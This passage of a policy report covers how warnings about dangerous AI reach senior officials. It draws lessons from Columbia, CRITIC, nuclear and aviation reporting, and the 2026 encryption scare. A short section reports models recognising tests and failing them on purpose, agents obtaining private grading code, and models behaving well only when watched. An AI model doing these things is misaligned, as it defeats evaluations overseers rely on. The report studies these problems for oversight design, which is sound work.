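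The engineers had made their own request through Rodney Rocha, one of the leaders of their group. When they heard that NASA would not seek pictures, they took this as a final answer to their request, although the managers had partly been responding to the earlier one. They also learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", but nobody could explain what that meant. They needed pictures to find out how serious the damage was, but they first had to show that it was serious enough to justify taking them.

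Rocha had sent the request through his own engineering department because the mission's managers had taken little part in the group's work. As a result, managers saw it as something engineers would like to have, not something the mission needed. After the refusal, he wrote an e-mail calling it "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

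Ham had already told a meeting that the foam strike hardly mattered for the current flight, since NASA could do little about any damage. An official who sees no options has little reason to ask for evidence. In his request, Rocha described the uncertainty well and mentioned some possible changes to the re-entry, but he did not give a date after which pictures would be useless or raise the possibility of a rescue.

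Secrecy made matters worse because nobody in the mission's chain of command was cleared to know what the government's best imaging systems could do. Managers doubted that the pictures would be good enough, but there is no evidence that any of them tried to find out. An AI company's executives could likewise dismiss a theft warning without knowing what the intelligence agencies could detect.

Important doubts were also lost as the engineers' findings were passed on. On 24 January the engineers reported that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed that it was very uncertain. They had applied a computer model designed for small debris to a piece about 400 times larger than those used to test it. An hour later a manager summarised their findings aloud to Ham's team without their charts, and nobody at that meeting asked a technical question. NASA also had safety staff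 whose job was to challenge such conclusions, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they stayed silent and so could not provide "checks and balances".

The 90-minute reversal may already have come too late. A later NASA study found that the shuttle *Atlantis* could have reached the crew between 10 and 15 February, after which *Columbia* would have run out of the canisters that cleaned its air. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered a rescue conceivable if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage was potentially catastrophic. Hale made his call on the seventh day, and only the first request, made on the second day, had left much time.

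Pictures might not have settled the question either. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites could have detected the damage, CBS News reported. NASA's rescue study assumed that the pictures would be inconclusive and that astronauts would have to inspect the wing on a spacewalk. Managers arguably gave up an easy chance to learn more, though nobody can know whether learning more would have saved the crew.

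### Triggers, dissent channels and skipping levels

Several proposals would make it harder for a warning to stall without anyone noticing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes some of them for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks. Most would also suit a company or an agency.

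Mandatory triggers are the simplest approach. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders on a fixed schedule, whenever a model's effective computing power (which also accounts for better algorithms) grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for halting work, so leaders would hear of a problem while they still had options. Staff would not have to decide whether a result was alarming enough to mention, which should make a warning more likely to get past the first link in the chain.

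But a rule can trigger an investigation without ensuring that a decision-maker hears the investigators' concerns. NASA's rules required a closer look at the foam strike because it was outside previous experience, and a team of engineers assembled within days. Managers did not give the team the official status that would have put a manager in charge of it, so the team had a deadline for its results but nobody was responsible for listening to its concerns.

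A dissent channel is for cases where managers have heard a concern and dismissed it. Many agencies let staff register disagreement, but Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only let staff report a concern from those that must resolve it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, a three-person panel reviews the case. Ideally, its members have the right expertise and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the decision. In the AI project, a representative could present the case so that the employee stayed anonymous.

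Such a channel would have given Rocha somewhere to send his e-mail, although a panel that took a month would not have helped. An AI version would need an emergency track with a deadline in hours. Its users would also need legal protection, because fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using existing channels, and whether federal whistleblower law covers them is untested.

Employees who are allowed to skip levels of management can take an urgent warning straight to someone senior. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by telling one designated person, who would carry out the instruction. That person would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate people. The employee might have an hour to justify the halt, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval.

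Letting staff start a pause themselves risks sabotage, since a spy or a disgruntled employee could claim to be worried about safety. Limiting the first pause to an hour makes this risk tolerable, unless someone does it every day. A more cautious version would let staff request a pause and have a separate team decide quickly. That seems reasonable for most dangers, but it loses time when a few minutes might matter.

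A written rule that lets staff raise warnings would not be enough. After the accident, NASA's leaders said engineers had been obliged to speak up, but engineers said they had feared ridicule if they did. Staff will judge the rule by what happens to the first person who uses it to raise a warning that turns out to be wrong.

### Cleared experts, briefings and drills

The people receiving a warning need preparation too. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues argue that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and cannot bring in outsiders quickly enough. Even the faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months, according to the full report from the Institute for Law & AI, so an expert who applied on the first day of a two-week emergency would arrive long after it ended. The highest clearances can take six months to more than a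 year.

One ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs, obtain security clearances in advance and train together, and the government could call them up for short periods, like military reservists. Agencies could also keep experts on retainer under contracts that take effect immediately. A reserve would cost less than permanently employing hundreds of specialists at near-industry salaries, and its members would know the latest models from their daily work.

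That second advantage creates a conflict of interest. Many suitable experts work for AI companies and own shares in them, so a reservist might have to advise on whether to shut down an employer's product, or a rival's. Experts would be reluctant to sell their shares for a few weeks' service. The government could bar reservists from cases involving their own employer, but in June that would have excluded the people who knew Mythos best. Companies might also refuse to release their specialists during a crisis, when the companies would need them most. A large proportion of AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and cannot normally obtain a security clearance.

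Briefings for senior officials are cheaper and could begin at once. Wasil and colleagues recommend more briefings and training on AI threats, and stress skills such as forecasting as well as technical knowledge. If an official has already heard how automated AI research could run out of control, staff only need to tell them that it may have started. The briefings would have to be repeated often because officials change jobs. Before 2001, supervisors at FBI headquarters typically stayed for two years or less, and CAISI has lost directors much faster.

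Drills would show whether any of these arrangements worked. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board recommended that shuttle managers practise handling emergencies that had many unknowns and required them to work with organisations in other places. In an AI drill, organisers could give a tester an invented result at 09:00 and record when each person received it and passed it on.

Suppose that in a drill, a warning reaches the tester's manager after 40 minutes, the company's lawyers hold it for 26 hours, and CAISSI takes another eight hours to get it to the White House. The lawyers account for about three-quarters of the delay, so buying CAISSI a faster communications system would achieve little. Organisers should also compare the tester's original words with what the official heard, because a drill that measured only speed would have missed what went wrong at NASA on 24 January. The State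 Department already runs timed exercises for CRITIC, the government's system for its most urgent intelligence messages, and aims to deliver each message in under ten minutes.

Companies and governments have tried parts of some of these proposals for AI:

| Proposal | Nearest thing tried for AI | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory triggers** | State incident reporting laws; labs' own rules for testing models as computing power grows | A duty to tell a senior national security official |
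| **Dissent channel** | Anonymous reporting inside large developers under SB 53, with monthly updates | A duty to resolve the concern, and an independent panel |
| **Skipping levels** | CAISSI's informal line to a White House office; SB 53's protection for some staff who go to the government | A formal rule, and protection for most employees and all contractors |
| **Reserve of cleared experts** | Not established | Not established |
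| **Senior briefings** | Anthropic's briefings on Mythos in spring 2026 | A regular schedule that does not depend on a company's choice |
| **Timed drills** | Not established | Not established |

### The case for hierarchy

Intermediaries also do useful work by filtering reports. In 2001 the chief of one FBI unit reviewed 30 to 45 memos a day and relied on seven analysts to pick out what mattered from a far larger volume of intelligence. If 200 AI reports a week went directly to the National Security Adviser, and each took five minutes to read, reading them all would take almost 17 hours. The Adviser would soon stop reading them, and the serious warning would still be missed.

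Each level can also catch mistakes. A manager may know that a similar result last month came from a faulty test, and an analyst at another agency may recognise a supposed attack as an authorised exercise. NASA's official channels for image requests existed partly for this reason. The day after NASA withdrew its request for pictures of *Columbia*, a NASA liaison officer asked the military to confirm future requests through those channels, so that they would not "spin the community up about potential problems". The message also said the shuttle was in excellent shape. Checking requests to prevent false alarms is sensible in general, but it was badly wrong in this case because the shuttle had been fatally damaged.

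The events of June 2026 show what can go wrong when too few people check a warning on its way up. Andy Jassy's warning about Fable 5 led to an order within about a day, possibly without any technical check by the government's own evaluators. Senator Warner's account of the NSA's tests also bypassed most of the hierarchy, which may be why a list of flaws came to be described as a break-in.

A hierarchy can keep most of its benefits if the people in the middle may comment on an urgent warning but not stop it silently. Each would have perhaps two hours to add a note, such as "we have seen this before" or "the test was sound". The original warning would then go up with the notes. Anyone who wanted to hold it back would have to sign a written reason, which the sender could read and challenge. The rule would cover only warnings that met a published standard of severity and urgency, and ordinary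 reports could still go through the normal process. Staff would sometimes exaggerate to meet the standard, but a record of who had done so, and how often, would help officials decide how much weight to give the next warning.

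## How can officials tell a real alarm from a false one?

Officials usually have to act before they can be sure an alarm is real, so how far they go should depend on how strong the evidence is. One credible report can justify a telephone call or a short pause, but a shutdown should normally wait for a second, independent check. The encryption scare of late 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell real alarms from false ones. Within about three weeks, the public heard a false rumour, news of a real discovery that threatened nobody, and news of another real discovery that worried the NSA. Many people thought all three were the same story.

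### Missed warnings and false alarms

An official can err by ignoring a true warning or by acting on a false one. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic believed, the disputed 12 June order against Fable 5 was the second kind of error.

When time is short, officials are more likely to act on a false alarm and also more likely to miss a real one. An official with a month to decide can ask another team to repeat a worrying test, but one with only two days has to rely on the first report, before anyone has checked it for mistakes. Officials who act on unchecked reports will act on more false alarms, and those who insist on the usual proof may not get it in time to respond to a real emergency.

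CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a think-tank report, describes the same tension in AI policy generally. Good rules need evidence, but defences take time to build, so a government that waits for full evidence may act too late. The report also warns that a disaster could cause a public backlash like the one against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. False alarms also do harm, because people who have cancelled a week's work for nothing will be slower to answer the next call.

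### Two emergencies in 200 reports

Real emergencies are rare, so most of the reports that pass even a good check will be false. Suppose a government office receives 200 reports a year, of which two describe real emergencies. Its staff pass on 90% of the real reports and, by mistake, 5% of the false ones. Senior officials therefore receive about 12 reports (0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 198 = 11.7), and only about 15% of them are real. Most are false even though the staff rejected 95% of the false reports, because the office received 99 false reports for every real one.

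If a second team checks those 12 reports with the same error rates and without relying on the first team's work, about two reports a year pass, and 77% of them are real (1.62 out of 2.12). But each check wrongly rejects a tenth of the real reports, so 19% of real emergencies never reach a senior official (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). At two emergencies a year, the office would miss one roughly every two and a half years.

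The office could instead have both teams check every report and send up any that either team believed. It would then miss only 1% of real emergencies, but it would send up about 21 reports a year, and fewer than one in ten would be real.

The 77% figure also depends on the second team being independent. If that team runs the same faulty test, or reads the first team's conclusion before starting, it will tend to repeat the first team's mistakes, and the share of reports that are real could stay close to 15%.

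### Severity levels and reversible first steps

A 15% chance that an emergency is real is often enough to justify acting. A step is worth taking if *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the report is real, *L* is the harm the step would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the step. If the probability is 15%, the harm prevented must be more than about 6.7 times the cost of the step, and if it is 77%, only about 1.3 times.

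If thousands of lives are at stake, the formula would justify almost any step, including a shutdown, on a 15% chance that the alarm is real. Starting with a reversible step would give officials time to make the second check and then choose better. If they asked a lab to delay wider access to a model for two days after each of the 12 reports, the delays would total 24 days a year, about 20 of them because of false alarms. Twelve shutdowns a year would be intolerable, but if officials kept shutdowns for reports that passed both checks, they would order a needless one about every two years.

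Some steps that look mild cannot be undone. For example, attackers may learn where to look from a public announcement, and they will still know after a correction.

Severity levels would save officials from assessing each warning from scratch. The example scale below grades the possible harm and the time left separately from confidence, because a single score would make a grave but doubtful report look the same as a trivial but certain one.

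| Level | What the report describes | On one credible report | After a second, independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watch** | No grave harm in prospect | Keep the records and ask the sender for updates | Plan defences at the normal pace |
| **Serious** | Possible grave harm, with months or more to prepare | Tell a senior decision-maker's staff that day and start a second check | Warn the people who need to prepare |
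| **Emergency** | Possible grave harm within hours, days or a few weeks | Call a senior decision-maker at once and ask the company to pause while others check | Use legal powers, including a shutdown |

Staff should pass on a warning before checking it if the check and the response together would take longer than the time left. In the San Francisco example, a second test would finish on Thursday 10 December, and 400 more employees would get access to the model on Friday. If staff waited for the result, the company would have only a day to change its plans. A call on Monday takes a few minutes, and the caller can say that one team has run the test once. When months remain, staff lose little by checking first, and they avoid needless alarm.

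Early alerts should state the odds that they are real. A National Security Adviser who hears "about one chance in six" 12 times a year has no reason to feel misled when 10 of the reports turn out to be false. The office should also recheck the reports that the second team rejected, because about 2% of them would be real, compared with 0.1% of those that failed the first check.

### What makes a warning credible?

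The most basic evidence is a test that another team can repeat. The sender should supply the questions, the settings and the scoring, and say how many attempts the model needed, since one success in 500 tries means something different from 45 in 50. A failed repeat does not always refute the first result, because the second team may have had worse tools. *After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino, notes that testers routinely underestimate how much a model gains from the software and tools around it.

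Logs are better evidence of what a model has done. They can show each command in order, with times, and officials can compare them with the records of whoever the model affected. But the company holds the logs, so one of the officials' first requests after an alert should be that it delete nothing.

A second evaluator helps most when it designs its own test, because two evaluators who use the same benchmark may both be misled by the same flaw in it.

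Direct access to the model is the hardest evidence to get and the most useful in a dispute, because it lets the government's experts try variations that nobody reported. Ortega would give the agency investigating an incident extensive "black-box" access, to send the model tasks and read its answers, and some "white-box" access to the model's inner workings. He noted in 2025 that no tool could reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer, so white-box access would mainly speed up the other tests.

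### Models that recognise a test

According to Rosen and Covino, models increasingly show that they can tell when they are being evaluated. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could fail it on purpose but cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks unless it has obtained the answers. That exception matters because OpenAI's agents obtained private grading code in July.

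Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous skill, and a test detects the skill in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A clean result then lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If half of the dangerous models hide the skill during the test, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%. Repeating the test would hardly help, because a model that hid its skill the first time would probably do so again.

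Tests of how a model tends to behave can miss real dangers or raise false alarms. A model may behave well because it detects signs that it is being watched, or badly because the situation looks staged and it follows the apparent script. Logs from ordinary work are better evidence of how it behaves because ordinary work is less likely to look like a test.

### Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography

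On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results that an internal version of Claude had found. Over the next two weeks rumours spread, including false claims on social media that AI had broken RSA, one of the main encryption methods on the internet (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). By 29 November cryptographers had formed a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to assess such discoveries (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). CIRG lists 21 members, most of them academics.

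The next day, Anthropic published four papers with computer-checked proofs. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattice problems, the mathematics behind two of NIST's "post-quantum" standards. Those standards are meant to keep data safe from powerful quantum computers that may exist in future. The other three support the security of lattice encryption.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer and are still impractical. The new method gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows, but the standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding more components. The discovery was a real advance, but it threatened no system in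 use. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would affect the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack did not break lattice encryption.

This evidence was very strong, because anyone could check the proofs and independent experts had two weeks to examine the results before they became public. CIRG also asked labs to report what else they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Those details would help officials triage warnings, because an official who hears only about successful attacks cannot tell how unusual they are.

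### The unpublished discoveries

Two days later, on Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. They did not say which kind of encryption was affected or whether the announcement concerned Anthropic's papers. An official who had read the panel's verdict on Monday could easily have assumed that Wednesday's warning was about the same matter and dismissed it.

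Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cleared up part of the confusion on Thursday, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the unpublished discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That evening NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and wanted organisations to adopt them much faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement named no vulnerable algorithm and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

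The cryptographers were the first known recipients of the published papers, and it is unclear when NIST heard about them. The US government was the first to hear of the unpublished discoveries. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had "promptly reported" them to the government. They did not say which office they told, and they withheld the exact dates of the discoveries. The NCSC learned of the matter from its American partner through classified channels, and Cloudflare, which protects a large share of web traffic, received a briefing.

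Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped using AI for cryptography research at the NSA's request, and Anthropic had done so by October, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. If Anthropic paused in response to the discoveries, the NSA knew of them at least a month before the public warning. The pause was also a good first step on early evidence, because the companies could resume the work if the alarm proved false.

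### How serious were they?

The official statements seem to conflict. The three American agencies jointly said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA's release called the threat "significant", according to the extract in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the statements as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government.

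The statements can be reconciled because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit widely still matters to people whose information must stay secret for decades. The British Prime Minister's office also separated seriousness from urgency, calling the risk serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

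The NCSC and the two companies differ more clearly over deadlines. The NCSC kept its existing target, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their decision is better evidence of how serious the problem is than the words anyone used to describe it, because a rushed migration is expensive and the two companies know what they found. They may also expect future models to find more.

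People outside the government had less information. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told the public to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption were affected, then softened this to "follow the NSA guidelines". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the details of the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. The security writer Bruce Schneier then heard from a source he trusted that one of those curves was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" loosely. Schneier's source may have read Valsorda, so the two reports may not be independent.

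The confusion sent Bitcoin plunging and led a US official to say that people "don't need to hoard food", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to hasty upgrades that take down important systems. He understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so they could not correct the rumours.

An earlier case went more smoothly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum. They could act that fast because they had had weeks to check the mathematics. Publishing the details also carried little risk, since nobody relied on HAWK yet. In December, publishing the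 details could have helped attackers break systems in daily use, but a few independent cryptographers could have reviewed the details in confidence and told the public how serious the problem was.

Telling a real alarm from a false one may become harder. Reuters reported that the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant AI code-breaking discoveries and require security clearances for sensitive work. Labs would then know whom to tell about a discovery. But if the clearance rule left few outsiders able to check it, the public would depend on the judgement of the NSA, which itself breaks codes.

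### Thresholds agreed in advance

Rosen and Covino propose that the Director of National Intelligence's office work with the Commerce Department's testing centre (then still called CAISI) and the National Cyber Director to draw up an "indicators and warning" framework for AI. The framework would list measurable signs that models were getting close to endangering national security, and the National Security Council would help tie each sign to a planned response. Their memo also proposes a council that could quickly convene outside experts with security clearances once an incident passed a set level of severity. CNAS also recommends contingency plans for AI risks so that policy can change faster.

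Deciding in advance lets officials argue about what counts as enough evidence before they know which company will suffer, and it gives an aide who calls the National Security Adviser at midnight a rule to point to. But the memo's sample responses, tighter export controls and more spending on automated cyber defence, suit slow dangers better than emergencies. An emergency trigger has to start actions that people can take the same day. For example, if two evaluators found that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the Adviser would get a call within the hour and the company would get a request to freeze access.

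Thresholds also go out of date. Rosen and Covino observe that models master benchmarks as fast as their abilities advance, and once every new model gets nearly full marks, officials can no longer use the scores to identify the dangerous ones. A company that knows the threshold may also be tempted to stop testing when its model scores just below it.

The deeper objection is that the list will not include a new kind of threat. A framework written in the weeks after Mythos might well have covered models that find flaws in software but missed one that finds flaws in the mathematics underneath. Staff who rely on a list may also be reassured when a threat is not on it. Ortega's rule partly avoids this problem. It counts an event as an incident if the event weakens any claim in the company's safety argument, even if nobody foresaw that kind of event, but it still misses dangers that no claim covers.

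Testers could alert officials when a result is surprisingly high. They would write down the score they expected before each test and report any result far above it, even if nobody could yet say what danger it implied. Testers could also be allowed to send a few reports a year that need not meet any threshold. If each of the six companies in the White House accord could send five, officials would receive at most 30 extra reports a year.

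## How do other fields send urgent warnings upward?

An American intelligence officer can send a message that should reach the White House within ten minutes, and a nuclear plant has at most an hour to tell its regulator about an emergency. AI developers and evaluators have no comparable system. Aviation has a slower system that lets pilots report their own mistakes to a neutral agency, and the government has spent more than four years on a rule that would make companies report cyberattacks. An AI warning system could use the intelligence system's delivery methods fairly easily. The nuclear industry's list of reportable events would be much harder to copy, because engineers know far less about how AI models fail than about how reactors fail.

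### CRITIC

The Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary caught President Eisenhower's intelligence agencies unprepared in 1956. During Suez, an alert from the NSA's director took seven hours to leave the agency's building, according to NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?*. Eisenhower learned about the Sputnik satellite 24 hours after the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957. After the Lebanon crisis of July 1958, he approved a target of getting critical information to the President within ten minutes of somebody recognising that it was critical.

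US intelligence agencies send urgent warnings through a system called CRITIC. Before it existed, an urgent report took an average of nine and a half hours to reach its readers in Washington from the field. The procedures took effect on 21 July 1958, and the average soon fell to about an hour and a half, then to an hour or less by the end of the first year, according to Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*. Much of the early gain came from officers in the field marking messages "CRITIC" and communications staff sending those messages ahead of other traffic, with copies to all the main intelligence agencies at once. Later the NSA added a device that recognised a unique combination of letters and cleared the line to Washington.

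The current rules are in *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). *DNI Issues Directive on "Critical Information"* (Aftergood, 2015) dates it to 3 February 2015, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in 2026. Any government official in the intelligence community, however junior, can originate a CRITIC. The information must concern a possible threat so significant that the President and the National Security Council need to know immediately. Examples include the outbreak of certain wars, the assassination of a world leader and a cyberattack that disrupts essential services. If an official is unsure whether a report is true or serious enough, the doubt "should be resolved in favor of issuing a CRITIC".

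This low bar for sending works because Washington evaluates the message afterwards. Tidwell explains that some reports become alarming only when combined with others, and an officer abroad may have seen only one. Some headquarters staff misunderstood this and expected every CRITIC to be momentous.

Field officers made mistakes too. One message ran to 3,000 code groups, which would have taken at least half an hour to transmit on the equipment of the time. Another officer addressed a CRITIC personally to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so somebody had to wake him in the middle of the night to authorise its release while the intended recipients waited.

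The best public test of the system came on 15 April 1969, when a North Korean fighter shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people on board. The news travelled as follows, counting from the estimated time of the attack:

- **57 minutes.** A listening post in the region issues a CRITIC. Its staff have spent the time replotting radar tracks and asking other stations whether they can see the plane. It might have dived below radar cover after receiving a warning.
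- **63 minutes.** The White House Situation Room receives the message.
- **About four hours.** Henry Kissinger, the National Security Adviser, telephones President Nixon.

Transmission took six minutes, a tiny part of the total. The rest was spent deciding that something was wrong and then deciding to call the President. The listening post's earlier reports had gone to 43 addresses, but not to the squadron that flew the plane. The squadron learned of the probable attack only when the NSA distributed the CRITIC more widely, and then asked for a search within ten minutes.

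General John Morrison had to hurry between separate watch centres at NSA headquarters to piece together what had happened. HSToday reports that the episode led the agency to open a single operations centre in December 1972.

A similar delay may have occurred on 11 September 2001. The first aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. According to oredigger61's *Chaos Theory*, a personal blog post about released CRITIC messages, the North American air defence command issued a CRITIC at 9:49 and the NSA relayed it at 9:52. If those times are right, the decision to send took about an hour and the relay was again very fast.

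### Nuclear event notifications

When the operator of an American nuclear reactor declares an emergency, it must notify state and local authorities, then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately afterwards. It must reach the NRC within an hour. *Reporting requirements for specific events and conditions*, in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out the same sequence for sites that store spent fuel.

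The reactor rule, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets deadlines of one, four or eight hours for less serious events. An operator has four hours, for example, to report that it has begun a shutdown required by its licence conditions, and eight to report serious damage to one of the plant's main safety barriers. The calls go to an officer at the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed day and night. The NRC says it needs them because it may have to act immediately to protect the public, or may need accurate information because the public is worried.

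When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office early on the morning of its March 1979 accident, an answering service took the call because the office had not opened. The commission later installed direct telephone lines to the plants. Plants must now also open data links after declaring a sufficiently serious emergency, so the commission can see reactor readings without relying only on what the operator tells it.

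The NRC also cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance in its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), while keeping reports of events that might require it to act. By then it had two decades of reports from which to judge which ones were useful.

Besides reports from operators, the NRC gets warnings from its own inspectors and from plant workers. It stations resident inspectors at operating plants, where they can walk around, read records and attend meetings without an invitation. Workers can take a safety concern to an inspector or contact the NRC directly, and federal law forbids their employer to punish them for it. NRC staff then meet, normally within about a month or much sooner if the danger seems immediate, to decide whether to inspect, question the company or refer the matter to investigators.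 The NRC tries to protect the worker's identity but cannot promise complete secrecy.

The NRC publishes most event notifications, so outsiders can check what a plant reported and when, but not what it failed to report. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The damage had developed over years while NRC inspectors were working at the site. On-site inspectors can miss a slow problem that nobody has recognised, and a one-hour reporting deadline has no effect until someone recognises it.

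### Aviation's confidential reports

In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but their airline warned only its own pilots. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the pilots' association AOPA, says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, after the investigation revealed how little information the industry shared.

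The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system that lets anyone report an actual or potential safety problem. The FAA asked NASA to run it because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes details that could identify people, then returns the part of the form with the sender's name as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA promises not to ask for the identities, and it cannot use a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

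The sender also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record it but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

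A ten-day filing period suits a system for learning from mistakes but is far too long for an emergency. NASA screens reports for urgent information, removes names, and promptly passes the information to the FAA and others, but it sets no deadline for the sender.

The programme has received more than 1.5 million reports since April 1976, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training website. The FAA says nobody has breached its confidentiality under NASA's management. Both are good signs that people trust the programme, though immunity also gives them a reason to file. Neither fact shows how many accidents the reports have prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one kind of mistake may only mean that more people are reporting it.

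### Cyber incidents

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but companies still do not have to report under it. The law left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. In July 2026, the agency expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). A funding lapse at its parent department had delayed meetings with industry that spring.

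CISA sent the final version of its incident reporting rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Once the rule takes effect, the companies it covers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, from when they reasonably believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily.

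The rule's text is not public, so it is unclear which companies it will cover. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, lists this among the disputed issues, along with what counts as an incident and how the rule will fit with other reporting laws. Companies had warned that a broad definition would flood CISA with reports of minor events, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). If the final rule covers large technology companies, a lab might have to report that hackers had copied a model's weights, but not that its own model could help someone make a biological weapon.

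Compulsory reporting by companies has no track record yet. Meanwhile, CISA has tried to make voluntary reports more useful. In November it introduced a more detailed form, with questions about how the attackers operated and standard terms for their methods. CISA hopes to use the answers to recognize when apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign. Analysts in Washington used CRITIC messages the same way in 1958.

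### The four systems compared

| | CRITIC | Nuclear notifications | Aviation reports | Cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may send** | Any official in the intelligence community | The plant's operator; workers can raise concerns separately | Anyone | Federal agencies must report now; critical infrastructure companies will have to |
| **Trigger** | A possible threat that needs the President's immediate attention | An emergency, or an event on a fixed list | An actual or potential safety problem | A serious incident or a ransom payment |
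| **Deadline** | Ten minutes from recognition | One, four or eight hours | None, but ten days to qualify for immunity | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments, under the pending rule |
| **Who receives it** | The President, the National Security Council and intelligence agencies | The NRC's operations centre | NASA | CISA |
| **Known performance** | Average delay cut from 9.5 hours to an hour or less in the first year | Reports are public; inspectors missed the damage at Davis-Besse | More than 1.5 million reports | No record yet for compulsory company reports |

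### What could AI borrow?

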